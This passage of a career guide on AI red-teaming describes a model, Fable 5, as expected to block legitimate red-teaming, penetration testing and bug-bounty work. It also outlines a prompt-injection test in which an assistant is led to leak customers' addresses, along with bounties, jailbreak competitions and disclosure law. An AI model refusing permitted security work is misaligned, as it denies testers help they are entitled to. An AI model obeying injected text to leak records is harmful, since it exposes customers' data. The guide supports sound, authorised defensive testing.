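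1. The builder asks the maintainers whether they would welcome a test, then sets up a private copy with invented customers.
2. The builder writes 60 scenarios that vary the customer, the task and the place where the attack text appears, and puts 30 aside for the final test.
3. On the first 30, the builder tries known attacks with a free tool. An attacker model then gets up to 15 tries at each scenario.
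4. A short program searches everything the assistant sends out for the invented address. The builder also reads the attacker model's transcripts and counts the leaks that the program missed, such as an address spelled out in words.
5. The builder finds the cause, writes a fix and sends it privately to the maintainers.
6. The builder runs the old and new versions on the 30 unused scenarios and on 100 ordinary messages.

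Reading the transcripts by hand is realistic at this size. Thirty scenarios with 15 tries each produce at most 450 transcripts, which would take seven and a half hours to read at a minute each.

Suppose the attacks break 12 of the 30 unused scenarios before the fix. That is a 40% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%, so the weakness is clearly real but its size is uncertain. If the attacks break none of the 30 after the fix, the upper bound on the success rate is still 9.5%.

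In this case, the design of the fix is more reassuring than the statistics. If the builder only instructed the assistant never to reveal addresses, a cleverer attack might still succeed. If the builder instead changed the software so that the assistant can open only the record of the person who wrote the message, an attacker can't talk it into opening anyone else's. The 30 scenarios then mainly check that the change works and that the address doesn't leak by another route, such as a shared notes file.

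The fix might also make four of the 100 ordinary messages fail because two people in a household share an account. The write-up should report those four failures as prominently as the attacks that no longer work.

A project like this would be close to work that employers advertise, since both OpenAI and Anthropic mention prompt injection against AI agents. If the flaw is serious enough, it may get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which is the first example Anthropic gives of a public body of work. The project wouldn't reveal a new class of attack or show how safe the underlying model is.

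The maintainers might never answer or might reject the fix. The builder can still publish a careful account once it is safe, but should say plainly that nobody adopted the fix.

### Bounties, competitions and open tools

Submitting a finding to a bounty gets it judged by the company concerned, which posting it on a personal website can't do. Anthropic accepts disclosed bounty reports as public work, and OpenAI's cyber specialists spend part of their time on its Safety Bug Bounty.

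The disadvantage is that a month of good work may produce nothing to show. In the public bounty before Fable 5's release, about 100,000 attempts led to two jailbreaks. Some programmes also select their participants. For its biology bounty, OpenAI reviews applications, invites known experts, and judges eligible submissions on severity, impact and novelty, among other things, before paying an award. A beginner without a scientific background would probably do better elsewhere.

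Competitions are easier to enter and give quicker feedback. Kameron Bettridge, the engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's Arena, told Forbes that he began jailbreaking models for fun. He earned less than $10 per challenge, so if each took him an hour, he would have earned more in many part-time jobs. His total is also less than a tenth of the lowest salary Gray Swan advertises for its red team engineers.

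Many of the thousands of people on the site have probably earned less than Bettridge. He also already had a security job, so his story isn't evidence that the Arena leads to employment. But it was probably good practice, because he faced far more targets than a solo project would include, and other people had designed them.

*It's not a pentest. It's adversarial elicitation*, an online career guide, calls a ranked place in the Arena the strongest portable credential in the field. The job advertisements described above give this claim only limited support. Gray Swan counts experience competing in the Arena as a plus, and Trajectory Labs values jailbreaking competitions in general, but Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI mention neither. A ranking also shows only that somebody can break models, not that they can choose a threat model or write a useful report. Both are part of the job at Gray Swan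 itself, where engineers design the challenges, check claimed successes and look for cheating.

Work on open tools is slower, but it shows skills that competitions don't. Someone could add a probe to garak, correct a faulty judge in PyRIT, or write a test for Inspect, which UK AISI gives as an example of a framework that applicants might know. The maintainers review each contribution in public, so an employer can see how the person responds to criticism. Some maintainers work on red teams themselves, including Microsoft's. The vacancies don't ask for contributions to these tools, but such work fits Microsoft AI's preference for people who build frameworks.

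The best choice depends on what a person's record lacks. An experienced hacker may need to show that they can evaluate a model, so a careful project or a contribution to a tool would help most. A machine-learning student who has never attacked anything may do better to start with a few months of competitions. Either could then write up one finding in depth, since a long list of small successes is harder for an employer to judge.

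### Accounts, the law and disclosure

A red-teamer's traffic can look just like an attacker's. One participant told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had flagged the participant's lab for breaking OpenAI's usage terms and then banned its API access. The lab couldn't easily have avoided this, because its study needed harmful content. A solo builder could lose an account they also use for work or study.

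Models may also refuse to help with legitimate tests. In July 2026, Anthropic said it expected Fable 5 to block red-teaming, penetration testing and bug bounties, among other activities, until the company could better identify trustworthy users. Later versions block less. Running an open-weight model on the builder's own computer avoids both problems, but some harmful material is illegal wherever it comes from. For example, no portfolio project should try to produce sexual images of children, even to show that a model refuses.

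The legal risk is much higher when a project tests somebody else's live system rather than the builder's own copy. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make unauthorised access to computers a crime. How these laws apply to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account is less clear. Using a prompt injection to read another customer's data is much riskier, because the data belongs to someone who hasn't agreed to the test. A bounty may permit certain tests, but only within its rules, so the builder should read them before starting.

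A builder who finds a serious weakness should report it privately to the company, with enough detail to reproduce it, and agree with the company on when to publish. Reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 go to Anthropic's HackerOne programme. Anthropic doesn't try to stop techniques that reveal a model's system prompt, because it publishes those prompts itself.

Working attacks should stay private. A jailbreak can rank as more serious on Anthropic's severity scale once the technique is public, so someone who posts a working prompt to impress employers may make the problem worse.

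The public write-up can instead describe the general kind of attack, the affected version, the measured result and the date of the fix. It can also include the company's confirmation of the report, if the company agrees. A jailbreak often works on more than one company's model, so before publishing, the builder should test it on other companies' models where the rules allow, and tell each affected company.
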